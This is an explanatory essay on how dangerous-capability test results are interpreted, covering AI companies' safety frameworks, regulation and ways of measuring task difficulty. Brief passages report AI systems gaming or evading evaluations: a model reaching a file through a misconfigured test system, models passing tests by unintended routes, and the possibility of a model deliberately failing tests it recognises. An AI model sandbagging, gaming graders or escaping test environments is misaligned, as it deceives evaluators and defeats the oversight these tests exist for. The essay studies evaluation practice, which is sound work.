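# Capability gains and task easiness: how to read a passed dangerous capability test

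## What it means for a model to pass a dangerous capability test

A dangerous capability test measures whether an AI model has abilities that could help cause severe harm. AI companies run these tests on new models, usually before release, as do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Most of the models are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and code and can now also run programs, search the web and work for hours without supervision. The main concerns are biological and chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, and AI speeding up AI research beyond human control. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

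That document, from OpenAI, is a safety framework, which is a developer's published policy linking dangerous abilities to safeguards. Such a framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. A test becomes a threshold test, or red-line evaluation, when a developer uses its result as evidence of whether a model has reached a threshold. The result can affect how closely the company guards the model against theft, who may use it, and whether it is released on schedule.

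A model may pass a dangerous capability test because it has become more capable in general, in which case its skill would carry over to real cases. It may also pass because the task had an easier route than its designers knew. Often both are true, and readers can't distinguish the two explanations from the score alone.

### The parts of a test

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the parts of a test. A task is a single problem with fixed inputs and criteria for success. A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it instructions, runs its commands and returns the results. A grader scores the output and may be a program, a second model following a rubric, or a person. In one example, the model has to fix a login system that accepts blank passwords. It reads and edits the code through the scaffold, and the grader then checks that the fixed system rejects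 them. Since the scaffold does part of the work, the score measures the model and the scaffold together.

The last part is a pass mark, and whether a model reaches it can depend on how the evaluator counts repeated attempts, because results vary from one attempt to the next. A model that succeeds on 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³), but it will succeed at least once in three attempts about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). The 42% matters to a company choosing a customer service agent, but the 98% is often more relevant for a threshold test, since an attacker who can try again may need only one success.

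METR (2024), a nonprofit evaluator, described the full testing procedure in early guidance for developers. Testers first use a set of practice tasks to work out how to get the model to perform its best. They then run the model on separate test tasks, repeating each task as many times as it requires, and combine the scores from every run. METR matched example safeguards to levels of the combined score and to how fast it was rising.

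Nobody can run the most direct test of a dangerous capability, which, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), might mean prompting a model to carry out parts of weapons development. Safe tests also cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Evaluators therefore use proxies, which are harmless tasks that seem to need the same skills. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that performance on a proxy does not always predict what happens in real settings. It proposes that researchers measure how similar various tasks are, and rely on a proxy for a distant, dangerous task only after it has predicted results on nearby, safe ones. Its example threshold is an R² above 0.25, which means that the proxy accounts for more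 than a quarter of the variation in those results. This is a modest standard, because a proxy could meet it and still leave most of the variation unexplained.

One of the three common forms of threshold test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a practice computer system and retrieve a hidden string of characters, the flag. Grading is simple because a program only has to compare strings. But the practice system is built with a way in, and a real intruder has no such guarantee. Scores on these exercises can rise quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on one in August 2025, and its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

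Multiple-choice knowledge tests take even fewer resources to run. Evaluators use them to check, for instance, whether a model knows the biology that a weapons programme would use. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that models can answer these questions correctly through shortcuts, which inflates their scores. A shortcut is a rule that earns marks on the test but fails when the test's incidental features change.

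Long software tasks come closest to ordinary work. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set, consists of real problem reports from popular software projects. A solution counts only if it makes the failing checks pass without breaking any others. Anthropic reports that models' scores on it rose from 40% to above 80% in a year. Other sets include jobs such as training a small AI model from start to finish, so developers use tasks of this kind to assess whether a model could automate AI research.

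### From a score to a threshold

The 76% above is a score. People infer a general capability from it, something like "can break into computer systems of this kind, including ones it has not seen before". A capability threshold is a level that a company defined in advance. OpenAI's "High" level for cybersecurity, for example, covers automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Concluding that a model with the general capability has reached such a threshold takes a second inference, and either inference can be wrong.

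Researchers often skip the first of these. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that they report results on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, as if the results were the capability itself, although users and policymakers care about whether a system can do mathematics and not about its marks on one mathematics test. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, make the hidden assumption explicit. The usual practice of averaging the marks follows classical test theory, in which

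φ = θ + ε

where φ is the observed score, θ the true ability and ε random error. If the error averages zero and has nothing to do with ability, more questions bring the score closer to the truth. Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems systematically violate this. Their scores shift with the phrasing of a question, the settings of the model and the surrounding context, so the equation needs extra terms for each of these, and the extra terms do not behave like noise. If every question in a test contains the same giveaway, adding more such questions makes the score more precise and no more accurate.

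Another of the models that Jo and Wilson describe includes a "guess" probability, the chance that a test-taker without the required skills answers correctly by luck or through a shortcut. An easy route raises this probability, which makes a pass weaker evidence of skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluators give a new model a 20% chance of having some skill, and that a model with the skill passes 90% of the time. If a model without it would pass 5% of the time, a pass raises the chance that the new model has the skill from 20% to about 82%. If an unnoticed easy route lets unskilled models pass 45% of the time, the same pass raises it to only 33%. Evaluators see the same result in both cases, so they need the guess probability to interpret it, but a designer who has overlooked an easy route will underestimate that probability.

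A test has what psychologists call construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. Psychologists needed the idea because they cannot observe a personality trait directly, only people's answers to questions. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, define it for AI as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the thing of interest. With a team of 29 experts, they reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 16% applied uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to the scores. Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, argues that a benchmark fails if a system lacking the claimed mechanism can satisfy it. There is no agreed way to certify validity. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) applied two standard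 checks to the same benchmarks of economic work, one on the statistical structure of models' scores and one on what the scores predict, and got opposite results. NIST, the US standards agency, said in a January 2026 notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices for valid evaluation are "only beginning to emerge".

Showing that a model has a skill is separate from showing that the skill crosses a danger threshold. The CSIS primer defines a skill as dangerous when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. For example, a model that can explain uranium enrichment does not supply centrifuges. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) finds that developers' reports on new models present safety conclusions alongside observed behaviour but rarely explain how the developers got from the behaviour to the conclusions.

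### Readings of a surprising pass

When a model passes a test its predecessors failed, the obvious explanation is that the model improved. The jump from 27% to 76% is consistent with this, and OpenAI pointed to its models' growing ability to work on their own for long stretches.

A model may also pass because the task was easier than its designers believed. The wording of the questions may have given answers away, the model may have met the answers in training, or it may have found an unintended way to satisfy the grader. The task's easiness for that model is the share of its success that comes from such things, and that share is weak evidence of how the model would do elsewhere.

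Earlier testing may also have missed an ability the model already had. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes one such case. In a benchmark's original tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a common class of software flaw. When a project called Naptime gave the same model a new scaffold, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

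The right response depends on which reading is correct. If the model improved, it needs stronger safeguards. If the task was easy, the evaluators need to fix the test. If earlier testing missed the ability, older models already in public use may have it too.

More than one reading of a single result can be right, as happened with OpenAI's model Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest cybersecurity threshold in its framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports what came next. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried about contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test's material in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed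 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections using flaws it had discovered itself. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had met the threshold.

Memorization may well have contributed to the perfect score, but it cannot explain the discovery of unreported flaws, because there were no published answers to memorize. This later evidence would support the conclusion even if OpenAI discarded the perfect score.

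### Why red lines are hard to hold

People have long set tests for machines and changed their minds about the tests after machines passed them. Scott Alexander gives examples in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in September 2024. In the 1970s, some scientists suggested that beating humans at chess would show true intelligence. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by brute search through possible moves, people concluded that chess had been a poor test. In the 2010s, several researchers held that no machine could solve Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, without real understanding. For example, in "the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too small", the machine must work out that "it" means the suitcase. One of the GPT models then did this easily, and scientists suggested that its training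 data had contained all the known examples. Alexander allows that they may have been right, but nobody now claims that these models cannot handle pronouns. Even if the doubt about the score was sound, it was a bad guide to what the models could do or would soon be able to do.

Alexander offers three explanations and endorses all of them. The first is that imitating intelligence without having it turned out to be easier than people expected. The second is that pride makes people reluctant to call machines intelligent. The third is that intelligence may always consist of parts that do not look intelligent, so any mechanism seems like a trick to those who understand it. He writes that each advance looks like a trick on its own, but that the dismissals look like moving the goalposts when considered together.

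Alexander then applies this to danger. In 2010, people would have called it a warning sign if an AI lied to reach its goals, acted against its makers' wishes, or hacked its way out of a test environment. By 2024 there were examples of each, and each had a boring explanation. OpenAI's o1, for example, got at a file through a misconfigured part of its test system. Alexander doesn't dispute the explanations, but he worries that nothing will seem frightening once a real AI has done it, which makes a red line hard to draw.

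*What I'm Reading*, a reply on another blog, Rad Geek People's Daily, accepts that moving goalposts are a serious problem but objects to Alexander's suggestion that intelligence is a meaningless concept. It argues that a concept can be complex and fuzzy at the edges, with parts that lack the features of the whole, and still mean something. People have kept moving the goalposts since that exchange. In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, Ruthenis calls all AI-generated mathematics so far "conceptually stale", including the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which had a million-dollar prize on it, and judges even the peak of AI hacking "just not that scary". Ruthenis's reason for the view on mathematics is that the results are laborious constructions from known methods. That may be a fair comment on the mathematics, but the Navier–Stokes problem was still open until an AI solved it.

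Alexander's argument is weaker against threshold tests than against tests of intelligence. A threshold concerns what a model can do, and a trick that works on real targets does as much damage as understanding would. Deep Blue's search worked against the best player in the world, while ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot that Alexander counts as an obvious cheap trick, could only fool some people in conversation. For a threshold test, it matters whether a method keeps working when the setting changes, and evaluators can check this without deciding whether the method is intelligent. Kalaitzidis's criterion is also stricter than a threshold test needs, because a system that reliably breaks into hospitals should not count as a false alarm even if it lacks the expected mechanism.

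### Two opposite errors

One way to misread threshold tests is to explain away every pass. A developer can nearly always find an explanation (the answer was online, the target was badly defended, the success came from the scaffold), and some of these explanations will be true. But if the developer treats each one as sufficient, no result can trigger the threshold. The tests already tend to miss danger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) judges that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, and that most risk evaluations are biased towards underestimating the worst case. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a success sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but a failure sets no upper bound, because a better scaffold or further training might have turned it into a success.

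The opposite error is to treat every pass as proof of a dangerous capability. Barnett and Thiergart write that a success conclusively establishes a capability, which is right for the task the model performed. They add that it is unclear how far a capability shown in one context will carry into another. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) also warns that agents can excel on a test without acquiring the ability it is meant to measure. A developer who ignores this will restrict models unnecessarily and keep them from people who would benefit, including security staff who would use them to find and fix flaws. After a few false alarms, people will probably take the next one less seriously.

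For harms on the scale that the frameworks describe, wrongly dismissing a pass is a worse mistake than taking it too seriously, so developers have a reason to act before they know which reading is correct. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release before it was sure about the model, while it strengthened the safeguards and ran further tests.

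## How company frameworks and laws define a threshold crossing

OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra before it was sure what the model could do. Its safety framework is designed to work this way, as are those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A test score alone does not count as a threshold crossing under any of the three. Company staff consider the score with other evidence and judge whether they can still argue that the model falls short of the threshold. If they can't, they usually add safeguards, even though nobody has shown that the model has the dangerous ability.

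*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. According to METR's comparison of these frameworks, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve have provisions on accountability, but only seven address elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training.

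### Ruling a danger out

From October 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic used its tests mainly to argue that a model was too weak to have reached a threshold, an approach called rule-out. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the method in detail. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model past that threshold needed the AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, which protect against misuse and against theft by criminals and other non-state groups.

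Anthropic first checked whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one it had tested fully. If so, it had to make a four-part case:

- It had mapped the most likely and most serious routes to harm, including who the attackers would be and what was holding them back.
- Its tests gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills.
- Researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get sufficiently useful results from the model, even from a version without safety training.
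- It had forecast, informally, how far further training and elicitation would raise the scores before the next round of testing.

If Anthropic could not make this case, it had to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Anthropic accepted in a footnote that it might have to do this for a long time with models that are not demonstrably close to the threshold. It was in roughly this position in May 2025, when it applied the level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

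Ruling out a capability works well when the test is easier than the threshold. For its AI research thresholds, for example, Anthropic accepted a simpler check of whether the model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that can't do these tasks can't replace a researcher, so failing the check shows that the model is below the thresholds. Passing is only weak evidence that it has crossed one, because many people who can finish an afternoon's programming could not do the research. A pass obliged Anthropic to share an update on its progress, start testing for the thresholds themselves, and aim to have the level 3 security measures in place or nearly in place.

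In the earlier invented example of a test with an easy route, a pass raised the chance that a model had the ability from 20% to only 33%, while a failure would have lowered it to about 4%. If the evaluators will rule the ability out only when the chance falls below 5%, a failure is enough to clear the model. After a pass, the model still probably lacks the ability, but under Anthropic's rule the company must treat it as dangerous.

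If evaluators prompt badly, a model with the ability might pass only 60% of the time instead of 90%. A failure would then leave a 15% chance that the model has the ability, but evaluators who overestimate their test will rule it out anyway. Poor elicitation therefore leads to false reassurance, the opposite error from the false alarms that an easy route produces. The 5% bar is only an illustration, because none of the three companies' frameworks states such a probability.

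In the public log of changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some tests in the policy's first year lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk of having substantially underestimated its models to be low, and said it had begun tracking such gaps.

Ruling out a threshold crossing also gets harder as models improve, because evaluators run out of tests that the models fail. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold. It added that confidently ruling out a crossing was increasingly difficult and took more subjective assessments than it would like.

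### From a failed rule-out to a reasoned case

Anthropic rewrote the policy two weeks later. In version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company states that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It asks instead for analysis and argument that make a strong case for safety. Four smaller updates have kept this approach. The latest, version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July.

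Anthropic dropped pre-set tests when it moved to the rule-out method in October 2024, not in 2026, according to the changelog. At the same time, it dropped a rule to spend 1% of computing power on elicitation and another requiring a sixfold buffer between a tested model and the danger level. It had concluded that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the right buffer.

The bigger change in 2026 was to what happens after a crossing. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it had to put a specific package of safeguards in place or, if it could not, restrict the model. The current policy lists thresholds alongside two sets of measures, those Anthropic plans to take on its own and those it recommends for the whole industry. It does not promise to follow the second set unilaterally. Its reason is that if one careful developer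 paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. In it, the company must present its test results and other evidence, discuss whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, and explain why the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks. Internal experts write the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public mission, normally see the report only after that decision. The report needs their approval if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks. Outside review is compulsory only when Anthropic has significantly redacted a report on a model past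 the AI research threshold, or when the Trust asks for a review.

The thresholds have also become harder to express as scores. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework had a threshold for models that could significantly help expert-backed teams develop chemical or biological weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In May 2026 Anthropic replaced this threshold with one that a model crosses if a well-funded team could use it to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. It is hard to see what score on a question set would show that a model can do this.

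Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might. This fairly answers anyone who thought the old policy was unbreakable, but it is less helpful to an outsider who wants to know whether a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic concedes that one party's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

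### Precautionary classifications at OpenAI

OpenAI still uses fixed levels. It tracks three categories of danger most closely: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels for each. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before release. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

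In biology, a model reaches the High level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two criteria that OpenAI set out when it announced its concerns about Astra. The first is that it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

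Early in this process, OpenAI runs automated tests and checks the results against scores, set in advance, that indicate a model may have reached a capability level. It can follow these tests with slower, more thorough studies. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews all the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it.

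OpenAI's first High classifications were precautionary. In July 2025, it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run programs on a user's behalf, and treated it as High in biology. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. In both cases, OpenAI switched on the safeguards for a High model without claiming to have proved that the model had dangerous abilities.

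OpenAI went further with Astra. It evaluated the model over a few days in early August 2026 and published its warning the day after concluding that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring Astra's reasoning in all uses where the model acts on its own. Twenty-five days after the warning, OpenAI declared on the basis of further tests that Astra had met the threshold. "Cannot rule out" and "has reached" were therefore separate findings, though the first was enough to trigger most of the precautions.

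*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the framework barely describes the tests themselves. Readers have to look for them in the reports OpenAI issues with each model. The critique also notes that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to a Critical model, which may explain why some of the measures for Astra looked new.

### Google DeepMind's alarm below the threshold

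Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, explicitly distinguishes a warning from a crossing. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels. The company sets each one by identifying the main foreseeable routes to severe harm, then the minimum capabilities a model would need to make one of them possible. It also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, as an early warning that a model might reach that level before the next full assessment.

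When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google's staff and, if needed, outside experts assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. The plan will usually centre on safeguards. But if the model still seems far from the critical level and the risks remain acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold instead. In April 2026 the company also added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas, for harm that would be significant but not severe.

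Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how evaluators gave the model 12 hard hacking challenges, each of which tested a single skill, such as writing an attack for a known flaw. The model had between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, and a single success counted as solving it. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, which put it over the alert threshold for cyberattacks. The evaluators then tried it on 13 new challenges that simulated complete attacks with several stages, and it finished none of them. Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level but kept its safeguards in place.

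Google says it had commissioned the harder set of challenges because it expected the old one to become inadequate. The new challenges are also closer to the threat in question, since breaking into a real organisation takes several steps. A sceptic could still object that Google brought out a harder test as soon as its model passed the old one. A developer can always find a harder test, and the conclusion about Gemini 3 Pro rested on results that Google called preliminary.

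Google at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which under its rules is enough to require safeguards. Further analysis persuaded Google that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. Google later revised its framework, and under the new version Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold, despite doing significantly better than earlier models on one set of laboratory biology questions. Google says the new version is better calibrated to real-world harm. That may be right, since questions about laboratory work are a poor stand-in for building a weapon. But readers cannot compare the two models' results without knowing how much the alert threshold changed, and the report does not give the figures.

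The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the framework's new lower levels and stronger security but criticises it for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

A model might also recognise a test and fail it deliberately, which further weakens the reassurance that Google and others take from failed tests. If it succeeded, its low score would not be evidence of inability. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this possibility in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

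### What the law adds

The EU and California regulate this process differently. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, signatories commit to defining levels of risk in terms of measurable capabilities and leaving a margin for error. Their tests must have internal validity, meaning the result is sound for the setting in which the evaluators ran the test, and external validity, meaning the result is a reasonable guide to what the model would do elsewhere. Other people must also be able to reproduce the tests.

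The Code calls for state-of-the-art elicitation methods that minimise the risk of underestimating the model or being deceived by it. Where the danger is misuse, evaluators must at least match the effort that the relevant attackers could make. Companies have to turn these standards into procedures. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers a template, written as if by a hypothetical developer, with separate headings for qualified teams, adequate resources, the choice of suitable tests and rigour in running them.

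California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is mainly a transparency law. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it sets no standard for test validity and no minimum for elicitation. A company that put weak tests in its framework and honestly reported the results could comply.

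SB 53 might discourage precise commitments. A company that wrote an exact pass mark into its framework would be legally required to act on it until it published a revision, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer general wording. Companies have also begun to separate their legal documents from their main policies. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU Code, but its own approach is still based on the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic handles SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents.

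### A pass by an unintended route

The frameworks contain very little guidance on what should happen when a model passes a test in a way the evaluators did not intend, such as by finding the answer online or exploiting a mistake in their setup of the practice system.

Anthropic's version 2.2 came closest to a rule. It required evaluators to check that results were due to the model's capabilities "rather than issues with the test design". Anthropic wrote this for cases where it was trying to show that a model lacked a skill, so the check was most obviously aimed at broken tasks that had lowered the score, but it would also apply to a score raised by an easy route through the task. Discarding such a pass would not have been enough to show that the model lacked the skill. Anthropic needed strong evidence of that, so it would have had to repair the test and run it again, or find the evidence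 elsewhere.

The current Anthropic policy has no rule on models that pass a test by an unintended route, though it does require outside reviewers to know how evaluations can mislead. Google's framework has no such rule either, and OpenAI's leaves the question to the people who review the evidence. SB 53 does not mention the problem. The EU Code covers it indirectly by requiring evaluations to be internally valid, since a score that comes from a leaked answer or a faulty grader is not internally valid in the ordinary scientific sense.

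Google's evaluators had to decide for themselves whether to count unintended solutions when they tested Gemini 3 Pro. The model solved 11 challenges, two of them by an unintended route. Experts read the records of those two attempts and concluded that the route had made each challenge only slightly easier, and that the model could probably have succeeded in the intended way. The evaluators counted both to err on the side of caution. This probably did not affect the outcome, because the score without them would have been nine, still well above the six that the Gemini 2.5 models had managed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had already set off the alert. If the score had been close to the threshold, the decision would have depended on the experts' opinion of what the model could have done, and Google's framework gives no guidance on how to judge that.

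### For and against fixed pass marks

The strongest reason to fix a pass mark in advance is that it limits what a company can explain away. The people who decide whether a pass matters usually work for the company that wants to release the model. If they have already written down the score that would worry them, they at least have to explain in public why it no longer does. A published mark would also let outsiders check the decision. At present, outsiders can read that Gemini 3 Pro was above an alert threshold, but not how far above. A company that knows the mark can also have its safeguards ready before a model reaches it.

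When Anthropic dropped pre-set tests in 2024, it said that such tests might miss new risks or be too cautious relative to the danger that matters. It also said that its best tests were changing so often that it was impractical to have the board approve them in advance. Gemini 3 Pro's results support the concern about excess caution. If Google had declared in advance that solving 11 of the 12 older challenges meant a crossing, it would have had to call the model critically dangerous, although the model could not complete a single realistic attack. Easy routes to passing a test make this problem worse, because evaluators often discover them only by watching a capable model take the test, after they have set the passing mark.

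These objections are convincing against a mark that decides by itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. They are much weaker if reaching the mark only requires the company to investigate and take precautions in the meantime, because a false alarm then wastes some time and money, and the company can still correct it. Google's alert thresholds and OpenAI's indicative marks already work roughly this way. But Google can move its alert threshold after a model has reached it, and it doesn't have to publish the old figure or the new one.

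## How the difficulty of a task is measured

A pass mark means little unless someone has estimated how hard the tasks are. A pass is surprising only if the evaluators had good reason to expect a failure. Evaluators estimate difficulty mainly by timing people on the task or by checking which other models pass it.

### Timing people

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four professional-level hacking competitions and rates each by its first-solve time, which is how long the first human team took to solve it during the competition. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Some earlier collections used points that organisers had assigned before anyone attempted the tasks, so their ratings were subjective.

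First-solve times were a good predictor of how 2024 models performed. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models without hints. At least one model solved 73% of the tasks with a first-solve time of 11 minutes or less, and no model solved any task with a longer time. If one of these models had passed a task with a five-hour first-solve time, that result would have needed an explanation.

First-solve time describes the fastest of many teams, so a typical professional would usually need longer. Times from different competitions are hard to compare. When the researchers split the tasks into guided steps, GPT-4o solved one that had taken the fastest team 52 minutes, but they cautioned against comparing that task directly with tasks from the other competitions.

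METR instead times individual professionals, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes. METR hired people with an average of about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and gave them the same instructions and tools as the models. It set each task's length at the geometric mean of the successful completion times, which a single very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. The shortest tasks, such as picking out a certain type of file from a list of four, take seconds. One of the longer tasks, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours.

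Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, and t is the task's length in human time. The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. METR chooses h and β separately for each model to fit that model's results as closely as possible. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and p is σ(0), or 50%. So h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it should have a 50% chance of success. β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon measures difficulty and has little to do with how long the model works, since models usually finish much faster than people.

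The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon is usually four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. Suppose a model's 50% horizon is one hour and its 80% horizon is 12 minutes, which makes β about 0.86. The curve then predicts that the model will complete about 36% of two-hour tasks and 12% of ten-hour tasks. One pass on a ten-hour task would be unusual but plausible. If the model passed most of a large set of ten-hour tasks, either it must be much better than its horizon suggests or the tasks must be easier for it than their length suggests.

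### Where human time misleads

People and models can find different tasks hard. Kwa and colleagues tried three models on a handful of real problems from METR's own code. The problem that the code's maintainers found easiest, adding simple comments to ten files, took them less than five minutes. It took an outside contractor 93 minutes, and the models failed in about 30 attempts. Across these problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, so the estimate of difficulty depended heavily on whom METR timed. The models' results fitted the contractors' times better. However, the contractors often struggled because they did not know the tools, while the models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of a real project.

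The relationship between time and difficulty also varies by field. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) reports that models' horizons are similar for mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, partly because models perceive images poorly. METR's software horizons are therefore a poor guide to whether a pass in another field, such as laboratory biology, is surprising. Even within software, OpenAI found no correlation between the price of freelance programming jobs and models' success on them, although price should roughly follow the hours involved, and the METR researcher who wrote the note still doesn't know why.

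Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across METR's data. They found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task were all passes or all failures. If the attempts were independent, with the chance of success that the curve gives, the figure would be about 60%.

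A 12% chance of passing a ten-hour task mostly means that about one in eight such tasks is easy for the model. If the model passes one, that task was probably one of the easy ones, and the model would probably pass it again. Repeating the task is therefore a weak check on whether the model can do ten-hour tasks in general, and testing it on a different ten-hour task is a better check.

Tidy tasks are easier than their length suggests. Kwa and colleagues scored the messiness of METR's longer tasks by counting how many of 16 properties each had, such as a changing environment or a resource the model could use up. Each property lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points relative to what the task's length predicted. METR's tasks had 3.2 of these properties on average and none had more than eight, whereas writing a good research paper would have nine to 15. A model that passes a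 tidy eight-hour test may therefore fail a real job of the same length.

Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. METR assumes in its curve that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of time. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and is close to METR's straight line elsewhere. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold. If a model can do three-minute tasks reliably, it should not be surprising when it passes a 25-minute one.

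Their version predicted results it had not been fitted to better than a straight-line version did on all 12 measures they tried. But their estimates of the models' abilities, when rescaled and plotted without being converted into human time, almost matched METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good guide to which models are more able, and by roughly how much, even where the hours on it are wrong.

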